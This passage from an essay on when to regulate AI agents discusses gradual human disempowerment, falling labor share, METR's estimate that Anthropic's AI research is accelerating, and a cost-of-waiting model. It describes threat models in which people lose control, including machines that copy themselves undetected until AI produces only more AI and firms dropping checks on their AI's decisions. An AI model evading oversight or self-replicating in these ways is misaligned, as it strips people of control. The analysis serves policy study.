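| 2 | 16 | 8 | Settling |
| 8 | 40 | 20 | Settling |
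| 31 | 132 | 66 | Waiting |

Settling the rules early is the better choice here if legislators would correct a mistake within about 15 years. This is a reason to set the rules through an agency that can amend them itself, at least where the agency is independent of the companies it regulates.

The cost of undoing a practice late (K) depends on what has to be replaced. It was low for share trading, where regulators added a pause at the exchanges. It was higher for petrol, where engines and refineries had to change, but the new rules applied to new cars first, which spread the cost over many years.

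A rule for new agents could spread faster than one for new cars. If firms replaced half of their remaining old agents every six months, the rule would cover 94 per cent of agents in use within two years. But much of the dependence on agents will be outside the software. A clinic can replace its booking agent in an afternoon, but it would take far longer to rehire and train the receptionists it let go two years earlier.

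## Will people still be able to set the terms later?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over companies, governments and culture as AI systems take over the work, even if no system rebels and each one does what its owner asks. This challenges the usual assumption in arguments about timing, that people will keep the power to impose a rule and that waiting only makes it harder. Governments did keep that power over leaded petrol. Removing the lead took half a century, but they could always order refiners to stop adding it.

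### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think being needed protects people more than votes or boycotts do. This protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy that didn't need people.

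If AI systems do people's work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and people's deliberate influence will weaken too. A union gains little from a strike if AI agents can do its members' jobs, and people without wages have little to spend. Markets also reward some harmful behaviour, such as selling addictive products, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

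Losses in one area then spread to others. A company that has replaced its staff can spend some of the savings lobbying against laws that would have protected those workers. In the end, people can no longer control resources or affect decisions, and may struggle to get even food and energy.

People could lose the ability to set the terms without anyone wanting that to happen. Companies replace staff with AI to keep up with competitors, and young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers another reason to use it. People might also stay well off for a long time while losing their say, so a growing economy wouldn't prove that they were safe.

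### A government that needs its citizens less

Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on pay. If half the country's workers go on strike, it loses 30 per cent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. Then companies replace most of their staff with agents, and the government taxes company profits instead. Once taxes on pay bring in only 10 per cent of revenue, a strike by half the remaining workers costs the government 5 per cent. It also has less reason to pay for schools, because its revenue depends less on a skilled workforce.

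Automated surveillance and weapons would also reduce a government's need for soldiers and police. Even a dictator relies on people who may refuse to fire on a crowd. He would need far fewer of them, and could often stop a protest before it began. Officials and judges also use their own judgment when they apply the law. If AI systems draft and interpret laws and advise ministers, elections may continue while voters, and even politicians, understand less of what the government does.

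Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Rentier states tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need tax revenue and can use the income from oil to keep elites and the army loyal.

Norway complicates the comparison because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. That may be partly because Norway still taxes its people and needs their work, while a highly automated country might do neither. But its history also suggests that good institutions built before a windfall can survive it, which is an argument for acting early.

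### Workers' share of income

One way to check whether American workers are losing economic leverage is to look at their share of national income. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy. Corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

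The decline in the labor share began long before AI agents were on sale. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that a separate official measure, which also counts self-employed people's earnings from their work, fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026. It then fell to a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

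A falling share doesn't necessarily mean workers are worse off. If an economy grows from $100 to $110 while pay rises from $50 to $54, workers have more money but their share falls from 50 to about 49 per cent. Something similar may be happening now, since corporate profits rose by 9 per cent in the second quarter.

Other evidence suggests that AI hasn't yet replaced many workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.1 per cent over the year, which is close to the average since the late 1940s. Output per hour would probably be growing much faster if agents were already doing the work of millions of people. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). But he saw signs that AI was replacing some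 younger, less experienced workers.

Software engineers are among the workers most exposed to AI. Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI has slowed the growth of their employment by about 3 percentage points a year. If that continued for ten years, the profession would be about a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been. Most of the loss could be jobs that employers never advertised, so there might be no mass layoffs to protest.

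On this evidence, AI explains very little of the long decline in workers' share of income, and perhaps some of the latest drop. But wages may be a poor early warning. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI still needs human help, then collapse before automation is complete. Wage figures can't test the theory if both rising and falling wages fit it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to measure AI's own share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make.

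### How fast the technology is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on how much time is left. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, if a law took two years to pass, models would make as much progress in that time as they would have made in four years at the earlier rate.

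The estimate is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Progress may also be slower on messy tasks that a computer can't easily grade. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because the published version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed, saying it could help other developers move faster.

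METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, if so, researchers must be getting a much bigger boost than the doubling suggests. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

To take a simple case, suppose models used to improve by two units a year, one from more computing power and one from better software. If computing power still adds one unit, doubling the total to four requires three units from software. Software progress depends in turn on researchers' work and on the computing power they have for experiments. If both matter equally:

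software progress ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments)

Tripling software progress with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much research work. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. She worries that the process could compound as better models speed up work on their successors. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but it also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

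People keep their leverage until AI actually replaces them, even if it could do so sooner. Faster progress at Anthropic doesn't make a hospital or a tax office reorganise twice as fast, but it does give governments less time to find out what is coming, and they may learn late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months later.

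### Votes, property and force

People would still be able to vote, and votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues counter that elections could continue but decide less. Pensioners also live in countries that still need their children's work, so their position might be weaker if a government needed almost nobody's work. Still, they are good evidence that people can keep political power for decades after they stop being economically useful.

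People would also own the AI systems, directly or through their pension funds. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so their history is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they can lose everything.

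Hadfield and Koh cite a much more pessimistic model, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and people can't reliably identify which ones. These faulty machines spread until AI produces only more AI and people have nothing left to consume. The result depends on that inability to identify them, so better inspection could prevent it.

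If the owners stay in control, most people may lose power to a few other people. Barr warns that a handful of winning companies could take most of the gains, although competition could make AI cheap and available to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect that even owners will lose control, because a company that checks its AI's decisions will fall behind one that doesn't. That is plausible for trading or logistics, but much less so for a decision like selling the company, which rarely has to be made in seconds.

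Force is the last resort, and governments still depend on human soldiers and police. A law to keep people in those roles would be easiest to pass while that remains true.

The history of automation is also somewhat reassuring. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to other jobs where employers still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may be able to do the new jobs as well. That depends on how far AI improves, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving now, people would keep much of their bargaining power, since even software teams still need them.

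### The cost of losing the choice

The earlier calculation about shopping agents assumed that a government could always make the right rule later. Suppose instead that waiting creates a chance b that people can no longer impose the rule, and that this would cost them L. The cost of waiting becomes:

H + K + bL

When the practice was easy to undo, settling the rule cost 20 million euros on average and waiting cost 15 million. If losing the choice would cost 500 million (L), a 1 per cent chance of losing it adds 5 million to the average cost of waiting and makes the two equal. If the chance is higher, settling the rule costs less on average.

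A large enough L could justify almost any early rule, including a foolish one. So the extra term should count only for rules that help people keep their leverage. A rule on refunds for unwanted purchases wouldn't do that, but a rule that kept people in command of the police might.

### Who could act now

Voters still have considerable influence. A backlash against the rapid AI build-out helped decide the American midterm elections in November 2026, according to Reuters. Congress could also demand the evidence that Anthropic withheld, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal to subpoena the company.

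Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments tax revenue from AI, require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. They regard such limits as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them. A drawback of sharing out the tax revenue is that people would come to depend on the government for their income just as it stopped needing their taxes. Giving people shares in AI companies might be safer than an annual payment, since a later government would probably find it harder to seize property than to cut a benefit.

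Competition between countries discourages all of these measures. A country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals, so the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least say. States face similar pressure. Delaware's officials, for example, warn that AI-run companies will otherwise move offshore.

AI companies have an interest in opposing rules that would reduce their profits, and even a company that favours slowing down might not do so alone. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR was then inside Anthropic measuring how much the company had sped up, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves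 on safety.

Public anger could overcome some of this resistance, but it may not lead to rules that preserve people's leverage. Voters are much more likely to notice a new data centre than a job that nobody advertised or a tax system that no longer depends on their pay.
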